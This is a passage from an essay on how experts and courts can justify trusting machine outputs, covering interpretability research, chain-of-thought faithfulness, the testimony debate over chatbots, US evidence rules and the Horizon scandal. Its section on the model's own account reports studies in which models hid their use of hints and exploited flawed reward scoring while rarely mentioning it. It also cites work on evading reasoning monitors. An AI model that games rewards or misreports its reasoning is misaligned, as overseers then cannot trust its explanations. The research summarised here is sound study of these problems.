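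This is a reasonable way to share out the credit, but it doesn't show how much comes from features appearing together. The border and the ring add only 50 points between them when each appears alone, and the other 30 come from the combination. The numbers also depend on what the software puts in place of a hidden feature, such as a grey patch or blurred skin. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so the software usually has to estimate the averages from a sample.

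### Testing an explanation

Saliency maps became popular partly because they look sensible, but their appearance can be misleading. A map for a photograph of a bird often traces the bird's outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a program that only detects edges, and has no access to the classifier, produces very similar pictures.

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. The network can then no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explained how it recognised birds should change a great deal. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled labels and check whether its maps differ from those of a properly trained one. They found that the maps from some methods depended on neither the model nor the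 data.

Results varied between methods. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the basic saliency map of a bird changed a lot as the weights became random. But when the software multiplied each value on the map by the brightness of the corresponding pixel, the bird's outline stayed visible throughout. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists guided back-propagation, a popular variant, among the methods that failed, and warns that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), Alexander Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that a method can also look worse than it is, because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation and can keep the maps similar.

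These tests are a form of calibration, with the saliency map as the instrument under test. A network with random weights is a known case, as melting ice is for a thermometer. An expert who uses a saliency map to explain a scanner's output is therefore relying on a second instrument and needs a reliability claim for it too.

Developers can also test whether a highlighted feature affects the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a method by Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues that starts from a blurred picture and restores its parts in order of supposed importance. If the explanation is right, the score should rise quickly. Gichoya and colleagues did the reverse, covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted. The networks' AUC fell, but never below 0.67. So the maps had found regions that mattered, but the networks could also get information about race from the rest of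 the image.

Covering part of an image can itself cause problems, because the model's training images may not have included black shapes. When Sutariya and Petersen blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, their model's average diagnostic AUC on X-rays from another hospital fell from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.738. Cropping also made race slightly harder to predict from the model's internal values, with AUC falling from 0.623 to 0.593. Sutariya and Petersen point out that cropping avoids the abrupt edges of a mask, which a model can learn to use as a cue.

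It is usually better to change one thing and keep the picture realistic. Suppose developers take 500 photographs of harmless spots and draw an ink ring on a copy of each. If the scanner flags 50 of the originals and 200 of the copies, ink causes false alarms, and a dermatologist who learns this has a good reason to discount a flag on a ringed spot. But the developers have to think of ink first, and nobody has yet thought of a change that would account for the networks' success with race.

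### Following the steps inside a model

Highlighting shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the model did with them. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces the intermediate steps in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. Its units are inactive most of the time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as numbers that end in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers could then diagram which units affected which. They checked the diagrams by altering the corresponding activity in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as expected.

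In one test, the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59 and found that it ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

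An expert can show that the model's actual method for adding 36 and 59 is sound. If the true answer is in the range from 88 to 97, say, and ends in 5, it must be 95, because exactly one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5. For this output, then, someone has retraced the process and given a good reason to accept the result, as the demanding form of the reasons version requires, although nobody needed that reason because anyone can do the sum.

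In a medical example from the same paper, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's answer was visual disturbances. Before it answered, units associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention, had become active. When the researchers suppressed those units, the answer changed to a symptom that fits a gallbladder problem better. A doctor would know that pre-eclampsia can disturb vision and could defend asking about it without mentioning the model.

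The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the second network captured only part of what the model did. Anthropic said at the time that people needed a few hours to work through the diagram for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

Finding a rule that experts did not already know would be more useful for science. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported on a model built by the company Prima Mente to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not been using as a sign of the disease. Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier around fragment length, and it also worked on a separate group of patients. The simpler classifier lets other scientists test the link between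 fragment length and Alzheimer's without Prima Mente's model, though they will still want to know why the disease would change the lengths.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts can sometimes acquire a model's knowledge without having it put into words. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters lacked.

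The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with the ones it rejected, and searched for patterns in the network's internal values that separated the two. Many of these patterns were no use for teaching, so the researchers trained a second program on positions that illustrated a pattern and kept the pattern only if the program got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded patterns that they could reconstruct from human games, since grandmasters presumably knew those already.

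Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions illustrating the remaining patterns. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and finally they tried new ones. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first. The study was small, and practice may account for some of the improvement, but the result suggests that the players had learned something they could apply to new positions.

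The researchers gave the grandmasters examples instead of a rule, and the grandmasters came up with their own explanations, for example that a quiet move prepared an attack on the other side of the board. Those explanations may not match anything in AlphaZero. But a grandmaster who understands why a move is strong can point to the threats it creates, and another player can look for a defence against them. The grandmaster then has first-order reasons for the move and no longer needs AlphaZero to justify it.

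Chess is a favourable case because the grandmasters could examine the continuation AlphaZero had calculated and see where it led. A radiologist who studied a thousand X-rays that a network had labelled by race would have nothing similar to examine. It also took some of the best players in the world to learn these ideas, and most people who want to know whether a move is good would still have to ask one of them.

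### The model's own account

Asking the model would be much easier, but its description of its method can be wrong, as the addition example shows. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Several experiments have measured how often the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

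Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with flawed scoring that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

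Omissions like these could matter a good deal in a hospital. Suppose a referring doctor writes "probably melanoma" on the form, and a model gives the same diagnosis, listing the spot's ragged border and uneven colour as its reasons. If the doctor's remark determined the model's diagnosis, the next doctor to read the output would mistake it for an independent opinion.

Hints are somewhat artificial, but Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models, for example, whether one river is longer than another, and then asked again with the rivers swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. They counted a pair of questions only if the model did this consistently. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.37% for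 DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention hints, however, so how far their reasoning can be trusted depends on the kind of influence on the answer.

One explanation is that models do not always need the written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues, distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have given anyway from reasoning the model needs to reach its answer. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, but if it needs a long calculation to use a hint, the calculation usually appears in the text. The evaluation group METR reached a similar conclusion in August 2025, after repeating the hint experiments with clues that were harder to use.

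A model might also shape its reasoning to suit the reader. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could control their reasoning when told to, for instance by reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% in its final answers. This makes deliberate disguise less likely, at least for that model. It does not rule out omissions like the one involving the professor's hint, because leaving something out takes no special control.

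A model can sometimes describe its own state accurately. Lindsey reported in October 2025 on artificially activating the pattern for a particular concept inside Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is more than luck would explain but far too rarely for a user to depend on its descriptions.

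### Can a conversational AI testify?

When a person explains how they reached a conclusion, listeners normally take their word for it. Whether users may do the same with a chatbot's explanation depends partly on whether chatbots can testify. They cannot if testimony is defined as a person telling someone something, but philosophers disagree about whether that definition is too narrow.

Freiman and Miller take a middle position with their notion of quasi-testimony. They list four ways in which a machine's assertions differ from a person's. Machines are not playful or imaginative, they work from scripts in a limited range of contexts, they make different kinds of error, and they have no moral worth. The first two differences fitted the automatic announcements and voice assistants of 2020 much better than they fit current language models, which can write imaginatively in a wide range of contexts.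 The difference in errors still holds, and on most views the moral difference does too.

Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman and Miller criticise, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony". She thinks a passenger who discovers that the voice is artificial has lost nothing, because the announcement still passes on knowledge. This reasoning holds for trains, since somebody at the railway company has the timetable, but not when a model produces a diagnosis that no person has reached, because there is then no knowledge to pass on.

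In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) proposes the category of technology-based belief for beliefs that people get from the content of a machine's sentences. Freiman argues that beliefs from chatbots fit neither of the usual categories, instrument-based and testimony-based belief. Theories of instruments cover how people read signs such as a fuel gauge and whether the gauge works, but not the content of sentences. Theories of testimony cover sentences but assume a human speaker with a moral character.

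In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) objects that Freiman gives only a rough sketch of the new category and does not say when such beliefs are justified. Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user who reads "Jimmy Carter was the 39th president" and simply believes it treats the chatbot as a testifier. A user who interprets the sentence before drawing a conclusion, as people do when they allow for a clock that runs slightly fast, treats the chatbot as an instrument. People can also treat each other as instruments in this sense.

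An advantage of this approach is that we can ask whether a user's belief is justified without first settling what a chatbot is. Iizuka also gives a simple model of a user who filters a chatbot's statements. If a proportion *a* of the statements are true, and the user judges each one correctly with probability *b*, then a statement the user accepts is true with probability *ab*/(*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, this is about 93%.

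The result depends heavily on *b*. If the user's judgement is no better than a coin toss, the figure drops back to 60%, and if persuasive explanations fool the user so often that *b* falls to 40%, it drops to 50%. A fluent explanation for a wrong answer can therefore leave a user worse off than no explanation. Iizuka accepts that nobody yet knows how good people are at filtering, and notes that their tendency to see a program as human may make them worse at it.

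The question of testimony matters less when the user can check what the chatbot has written. If the chatbot justifies a diagnosis by citing a ragged border, a dermatologist can look at the border. The dermatologist has to rely on the chatbot only for whether the border led to the diagnosis, and the experiments give least reason to believe it on that point.

### True explanations and good reasons

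An explanation can be true without being a reason to believe the output. "The scanner flagged this spot because of the ink ring" may be true, and a patient who learns this should become less confident that the spot is malignant. Conversely, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was false as a description of what it had done, but the argument it gave does prove that the answer is 95.

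This distinction helps with the dispute between Koskinen and Peters over public reasons. A false account of the model's process can still supply a public reason, but only where experts already know what counts as evidence and can judge it. But people need the true account to decide whether to trust the model's next output, because a scanner that comes with a good argument about borders may be responding to ink.

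Duede claimed in 2022 that scientists do not know the principles a trained model applies. This is still true of most outputs of most models, but there are now exceptions. Researchers have found the method a model used to compute a sum and an intermediate step in a medical answer, and they confirmed both by intervening in the model. These successes mostly concern short prompts or single features. A trace of one answer does not show that the model will use the same method for the next, and no one has fully explained the race predictions, though many groups have worked on them.

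As Duede's comparison with simulations implies, people also need to know when a rule holds. A doctor who knows that a model goes by the length of DNA fragments cannot tell from that alone whether fragment length indicates Alzheimer's disease in a patient who also has cancer, which can itself change the DNA fragments in the blood. Doctors can learn that only from studies of patients, not from a more detailed trace of the model's internal steps.

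## Courts that hear an expert in place of the machine

Jurors often have to decide whether to believe a machine, and unlike a doctor, they can't wait for another study. A defence lawyer can cross-examine a person who testifies against the defendant, for example by asking how far away they were standing, but can't cross-examine a breath-alcohol machine. A person therefore usually testifies in its place, such as the officer who ran the test, an analyst from the laboratory or the engineer who wrote the software. If reliance on an instrument can be reduced to reliance on experts, questioning the right person should give the jury what it needs to judge the machine.

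### Three ways to classify a machine's output

In 2003, US officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border and accused him of re-entering the country illegally. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had typed coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which marked a spot north of the border with a digital tack. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the tack was hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Judges generally exclude hearsay because the jury cannot watch a lawyer question the person who made the statement. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the tack was not hearsay because a program had placed it, though it agreed that a tack placed by hand would have been.

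In *Machine Testimony*, Roth (2017) uses this case to introduce three ways American courts classify machine reports. Some courts treat a report as the hearsay of the people behind the machine, as Delaware's highest court did in 2008 when it excluded driving estimates from the website MapQuest. Others treat it as physical evidence, like a knife, and ask mainly whether it is what the party offering it says it is. Courts may also treat the machine as a method that a human expert used. The judge then decides whether the method is sound, and the jury hears the output as part of the expert's opinion.

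Roth thinks none of these is right. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but the tack is useful to them only if Google Earth is usually correct. Calling the tack hearsay implies that some person asserted where the arrest took place, but no programmer did. A federal appeals court made this point in 2007 about a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The defendant argued that its data were statements by the laboratory's technicians. The court replied that the technicians had no independent knowledge of whether the blood contained drugs and could only refer to what the machine had printed.

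Roth accepts that programmers are partly responsible for a machine's output, just as a doctoral supervisor is partly responsible for a former student's opinions. But no court makes the supervisor testify whenever the student appears as an expert. A jury may need to hear from the programmer to judge the machine, but Roth denies that this makes the programmer the source of the machine's output.

This is a good argument against regarding the output as the programmer's testimony, but it does not affect the vouching version of the reduction.

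Treating the machine as an expert's method seems more promising, because the jury can hear from someone who understands it. But Roth observes that experts often just repeat a machine's output. Their testimony may create a "veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes largely unexamined. Jurors who watch a lawyer question such an expert may well conclude that someone has tested the result.

### How a machine can mislead a jury

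Lawyers traditionally worry that a witness may be insincere, speak ambiguously, misremember or have misperceived what happened. Roth describes three corresponding "black box dangers" for machines.

A machine may give false information by design. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A trained system can also learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In one experiment, robots learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to food.

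Roth calls a machine inarticulate when people misunderstand its output even though the calculation is correct. Roth imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" he has identified the robber, and who would explain under cross-examination that he means about 80% sure. Jurors who never hear that explanation might assume he means 99%. A program that reports the "most likely" cause of death is similarly unclear about how probable that cause is, and it provides no explanation unless someone has designed it to.

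Finally, a machine may make an analytical error. Breath-alcohol machines measure alcohol in the breath and multiply it by a fixed number, usually 2,100, to estimate the amount in the blood. Some defence experts say the correct number, known as the partition ratio, varies considerably between people. If a driver's ratio is 1,700, a reading of 0.08 corresponds to a blood level of about 0.065, which is below the usual American limit for driving.

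The officer who ran the breath test could tell the jury whether the driver had just used mouthwash, but probably not how the software handles the partition ratio. The programmer could explain that but was not at the roadside. A third person may know when the machine was last calibrated. So even for this fairly simple machine, the jury may need several witnesses, and it may still not learn about faults that none of them has noticed. Experts who reviewed the source code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine, found it generally reliable but identified several shortcomings. The New Jersey Supreme Court then required changes to guard against misleadingly high readings.

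Roth therefore wants courts to test machines as well as the people who testify about them. Before the trial, the defence could run the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. At the trial, the defence could show that the machine had given inconsistent results. Legislatures could also require other evidence of guilt where a machine's result falls within its margin of error.

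### Who must testify about a laboratory result

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona*, Kagan (2024) explains that prosecutors may not use an absent witness's "testimonial" statements unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose is to provide evidence for a prosecution.

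The Supreme Court applied this rule to a laboratory in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011). Police had charged Donald Bullcoming with drunk driving. An analyst, Curtis Caylor, tested Bullcoming's blood with a gas chromatograph and certified an alcohol level of 0.21. By the trial, the laboratory had put Caylor on unpaid leave for reasons it did not disclose, so the prosecution called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had not seen the test. New Mexico's highest court allowed this because it regarded Caylor as a "mere scrivener" who had copied a number from a machine.

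The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Besides the test result, Caylor had certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its label matched the report and that he had followed the protocol. His colleague could not say whether any of this was true, or why Caylor was on leave. The Court pointed out that the colleague could have tested the blood again and testified about the new result.

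In *Smith v. Arizona*, an analyst named Rast had tested suspected drugs seized from Jason Smith's property and concluded that they were illegal. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, Rast was not available at the trial, so another analyst, Longoni, used her notes and report to give what the prosecution called an independent opinion. Arizona argued that Longoni had mentioned Rast's statements only to show the basis of his opinion, not as evidence that they were true.

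The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) rejected this argument. Rast's notes supported Longoni's opinion only if they were accurate, so a jury that accepted his opinion had to accept her statements too. Smith had no opportunity to question her. The Court said that a substitute like Longoni may testify from his own knowledge about the laboratory's standards, usual practices and tracking of samples. He may also answer hypothetical questions, such as what a substance would be if it had produced certain test results. But he may not tell the jury that the substance in the case did produce those results when he knows this only from an absent analyst's testimonial statements.

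In effect, Longoni could offer higher-order reasons to believe Rast, such as the laboratory's good procedures, but did not have Rast's own first-order reasons. Higher-order reasons are often enough for a patient, but the Constitution also gives defendants a chance to find out whether an analyst like Rast mislabelled a sample or made up a result.

The decision leaves two questions open. The Court did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024). Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's testimonial report without describing it to the jury. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, says that most courts that have considered the question seem to think the expert may not.

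Both cases protect defendants against statements from people who don't appear in court, but neither requires anyone to examine the machine. In *Bullcoming*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion that the Court was not deciding whether prosecutors could offer a machine's printout alone. A court could therefore insist on hearing from the person who put the vial into the chromatograph without learning how its software turned the signal into 0.21. Roth argues that machines can be "witnesses against" a defendant, especially when a company has written secret software for use in prosecutions. The defence could not put such a machine under oath, but it could have a right to the information it needs to challenge the output.

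### DNA software and its source code

The problem is more serious for software that interprets DNA from several people. Analysts compare places in the genome, called markers, where each person has two variants, one from each parent, and the variants differ between people. In an invented example, a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one marker the victim has variants 12 and 14, and the sample shows 12, 14 and 16. The other person must have at least one 16, together with a 12, a 14 or a second 16. If each of these variants makes up 10% of the variants at that marker in the population, about 5% of people fit. The result is then 20 times as likely if the other person is a suspect who fits than if it is a random person. If the suspect fits equally well at ten independent markers, the ratio is 20 to the tenth power, or about ten trillion.

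Real samples are often much less clear. When there is very little DNA, some variants fail to show up and contamination may add others. Programmers have to decide how often each happens, how to tell signal from noise, and which population to use for the frequencies. These decisions affect every marker, so small errors can accumulate. If the right ratio in the example were 10 per marker instead of 20, the total would be too high by a factor of about a thousand. That hardly matters when the correct figure is ten billion, but in a poor sample it could turn evidence worth almost nothing into a ratio of 1,000.

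Validation studies can show that a program rarely links innocent people to a sample. Roth points out that the size of the ratio is harder to check, because there is no known correct figure to compare it with. A laboratory can partly check it, because if the ratios are right, people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons. With 10,000 such comparisons, a laboratory can check ratios in the thousands. Checking ratios in the billions would take billions of comparisons, which in practice means simulating people and trusting the assumptions behind the simulation.

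In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court considered a murder conviction that rested partly on results from the program TrueAllele. The program had analysed DNA from several items, including a guitar amplifier cord found around the victim's neck. It calculated that a match between the cord and John Wakefield was 5.88 billion times more probable than a coincidental match to an unrelated Black person. Wakefield's lawyers asked for the source code, but Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele, treats it as a trade secret. Mark Perlin, who founded the company and developed the program, testified instead.

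In 2019 an intermediate court called Perlin, rather than the software, the declarant (the legal term for the person who makes a statement). That ruling comes close to stating the reduction as law. The highest court also upheld the conviction, holding that source code is not a declarant, that scientists generally accepted the program's method, and that Wakefield had been able to confront Perlin.

Perlin was a far better witness than the substitute in *Bullcoming*, because he could explain the program's assumptions and defend them under questioning. But he could not have worked out the ratio of 5.88 billion himself, and he could tell the jury only about the faults he knew of. He also had a commercial interest in the program's success, so a juror might reasonably discount his word. The defence could ask him whether the code contained mistakes, but had no way to check his answer. Independent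 tests would have helped, but President Obama's council of science advisers noted in 2016 that most studies of such programs came from their developers. The council considered the method established only for certain mixtures of up to three people.

A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), another murder case involving TrueAllele. It ordered prosecutors to give Corey Pickett's lawyers access to the source code before the trial judge decided whether the program was reliable enough for the jury to hear about it. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection at which the defence's expert could take only handwritten notes and would be liable for $1 million if the program's secrets got out. Perlin argued that reading the code would be pointless, because a reviewer covering ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through its roughly 170,000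 lines. He said running the program on test samples was a better way to evaluate it.

Perlin had a point, because tests on known samples are usually better evidence than code review of how often a program is right. But code review can reveal things that tests miss, and a reviewer does not have to read every line with equal care. The court cited problems found in other DNA programs. After a federal judge ordered access to the code of a program New York City had developed, a defence expert found that it discarded some data from its calculations in a way the city had not disclosed. Roth mentions another program with a coding mistake that changed the reported ratios in several cases, though generally by less than a factor of ten.

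The two decisions differ about how much a developer's testimony can establish. In *Wakefield*, the court accepted Perlin's evidence and the published studies as enough to justify relying on TrueAllele. The court in *Pickett* wanted someone other than Perlin to be able to check what he said. The *Pickett* decision seems better, because a developer's testimony is most useful to a jury when the developer knows that an opposing expert has read the same code.

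### A rule for outputs offered without an expert

An expert testified in these cases, but a prosecutor might instead offer the output of a face-recognition program through an employee who ran the program and has no idea how it works. The federal rule for expert testimony, Rule 702, requires experts to base their opinions on sufficient facts and to apply reliable methods reliably. According to Furman, the rule clearly covers an expert who uses AI, but it is unclear whether it covers AI output offered without an expert.

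A committee of judges and lawyers proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the original text. Under it, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if a witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. It exempted "basic scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

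Opinions differed on whether courts needed the rule. One witness, whose testimony appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought AI evidence was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth answered similar criticism by saying that lawyers could already offer AI evidence without an expert.

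In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and produced a new draft. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, and requires the party offering the output to give notice. That party must ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

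In its explanatory note, the committee advises judges that if nobody can explain a system's results, they should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. An expert may overcome this problem by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The draft thus first requires something like the reasons version of the reduction, but accepts the vouching version if the tests are good enough. This is a sensible compromise, provided that judges check whether the tests resemble the case before them. The committee tells them to do this, and to ask whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. Roth warns that laboratories often validate programs under ideal conditions, while prosecutors are most likely to need them for samples too degraded or complex for human analysts.

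The rule has made little progress since. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), outside experts who spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's project on AI rules. Federal judges still have no specific rule for AI output offered without an expert.

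### The Post Office and Horizon

The most damaging failure of this kind involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, supplied by the company now called Fujitsu. Independent shopkeepers known as subpostmasters ran many of these branches under contract. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock it should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference. It could also prosecute subpostmasters itself, without going through the police or the public prosecutor.

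Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who offered a computer record as evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a public body that recommends legal reforms. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office had supported the change and called the old requirement "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

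The presumption works like an entitlement to believe computers unless there are reasons for doubt. Subpostmasters had great difficulty producing such reasons because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. The Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who says the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and come from what the operator typed in. Many of Horizon's errors were invisible from the counter, so subpostmasters were often badly placed to notice them.

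The old law, section 69, might not have saved the subpostmasters, because the person vouching for a computer did not need to know much about it. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in a shoplifting case that a store detective familiar with a shop's computerised tills could testify that they were working. But section 69 did require a prosecutor to find someone willing to vouch for the computer, and the defence could question that person.

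The number of prosecutions should itself have raised doubts about Horizon. According to Computer Weekly, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year before Horizon, and the rate then rose by 766%, which would make it about 52 a year. Some of the increase might have come from thefts that paper accounts had not revealed, but a nearly ninefold rise after the switch to a new instrument was an obvious reason to check the instrument.

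### What Gareth Jenkins told the courts

When defendants did blame Horizon, the Post Office relied on Fujitsu to answer them. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who knew the system very well, provided statements for a number of prosecutions. In October 2010 he testified against Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey whom the Post Office had accused of stealing about £74,000. The defence's computer expert could suggest faults that might explain the shortfall but could not show that any had occurred at Misra's branch. Jenkins supported the prosecution's case that Horizon was not to blame. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

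Shortly before the trial, Jenkins had written an internal note about a bug that caused discrepancies to disappear from some branches' accounts without being properly settled. The bug affected a newer version of Horizon than Misra had used, so it could not have caused her shortfall. But a jury deciding whether to believe assurances about Horizon would surely have wanted to know about it. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, had breached his duty as an expert witness and should not give evidence again. The Post Office did not give Clarke's advice to the people it had convicted until 2020. Jenkins told a public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood that the duties of an expert witness applied to him.

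Jenkins seemed an ideal person to vouch for Horizon, since he had helped to build it and could explain it. His evidence failed because the courts did not hear everything he knew. Defence lawyers could question him in front of the jury, but they did not have the documents they needed to know what to ask. The Post Office bears much of the responsibility, because it prosecuted the cases and had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence.

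More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, then sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and had done so many times. He found that the original version was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had not called Jenkins as a witness, though some of its other witnesses' evidence had come from him. Fraser therefore faced much the same difficulty as the jury in *Smith v. Arizona*, because he heard substitutes repeat an absent expert's statements.

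The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation, which was unprecedented. The Solicitors Journal puts the total at more than 700 wrongful convictions.

### Where reform of the presumption stands

Courts still presume that computers work. Members of the House of Lords tried to change this through a data bill in late 2024. One of them argued in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that the presumption puts the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it. The same article points out that software makers commonly refuse in their contracts to guarantee that a program is free of errors.

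In January 2025 the government asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Ministry of Justice wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records (Expert Witness Institute, 2025). This boundary could be as hard to draw as the one in Rule 707. Horizon, for example, both recorded what clerks typed in and calculated what should be in the till. The ministry also worried that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working (Law Society of Ireland, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Probable Futures, a group of academics, recommended in its response that developers and prosecutors be required to prove that a system is reliable.

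The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the government does not appear to have announced a decision. A reasonable rule might require little proof for a speed camera with a recent calibration certificate, and much more for a complicated system whose output is the main evidence of a crime. In either case, the prosecution should have to disclose the known faults, because the defence cannot ask about faults it is unaware of.

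### A system that people could have understood

People wrote Horizon's rules, and other people could find the faults in them and explain them in a way anyone can follow. Fujitsu investigated one such fault in 2015, after a clerk in the Scottish town of Dalmellington recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, so the clerk kept pressing the button, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £32,000, so the branch seemed to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu looked for other examples and found more than a hundred, spanning five years.

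Fujitsu also kept a detailed log of each branch's transactions. An engineer could have used it to investigate a particular shortfall and give a jury first-order reasons to think the money was or was not missing. The Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining this log. The reasons version of the reduction could therefore have held for many of Horizon's outputs if someone had investigated them and reported the results honestly.

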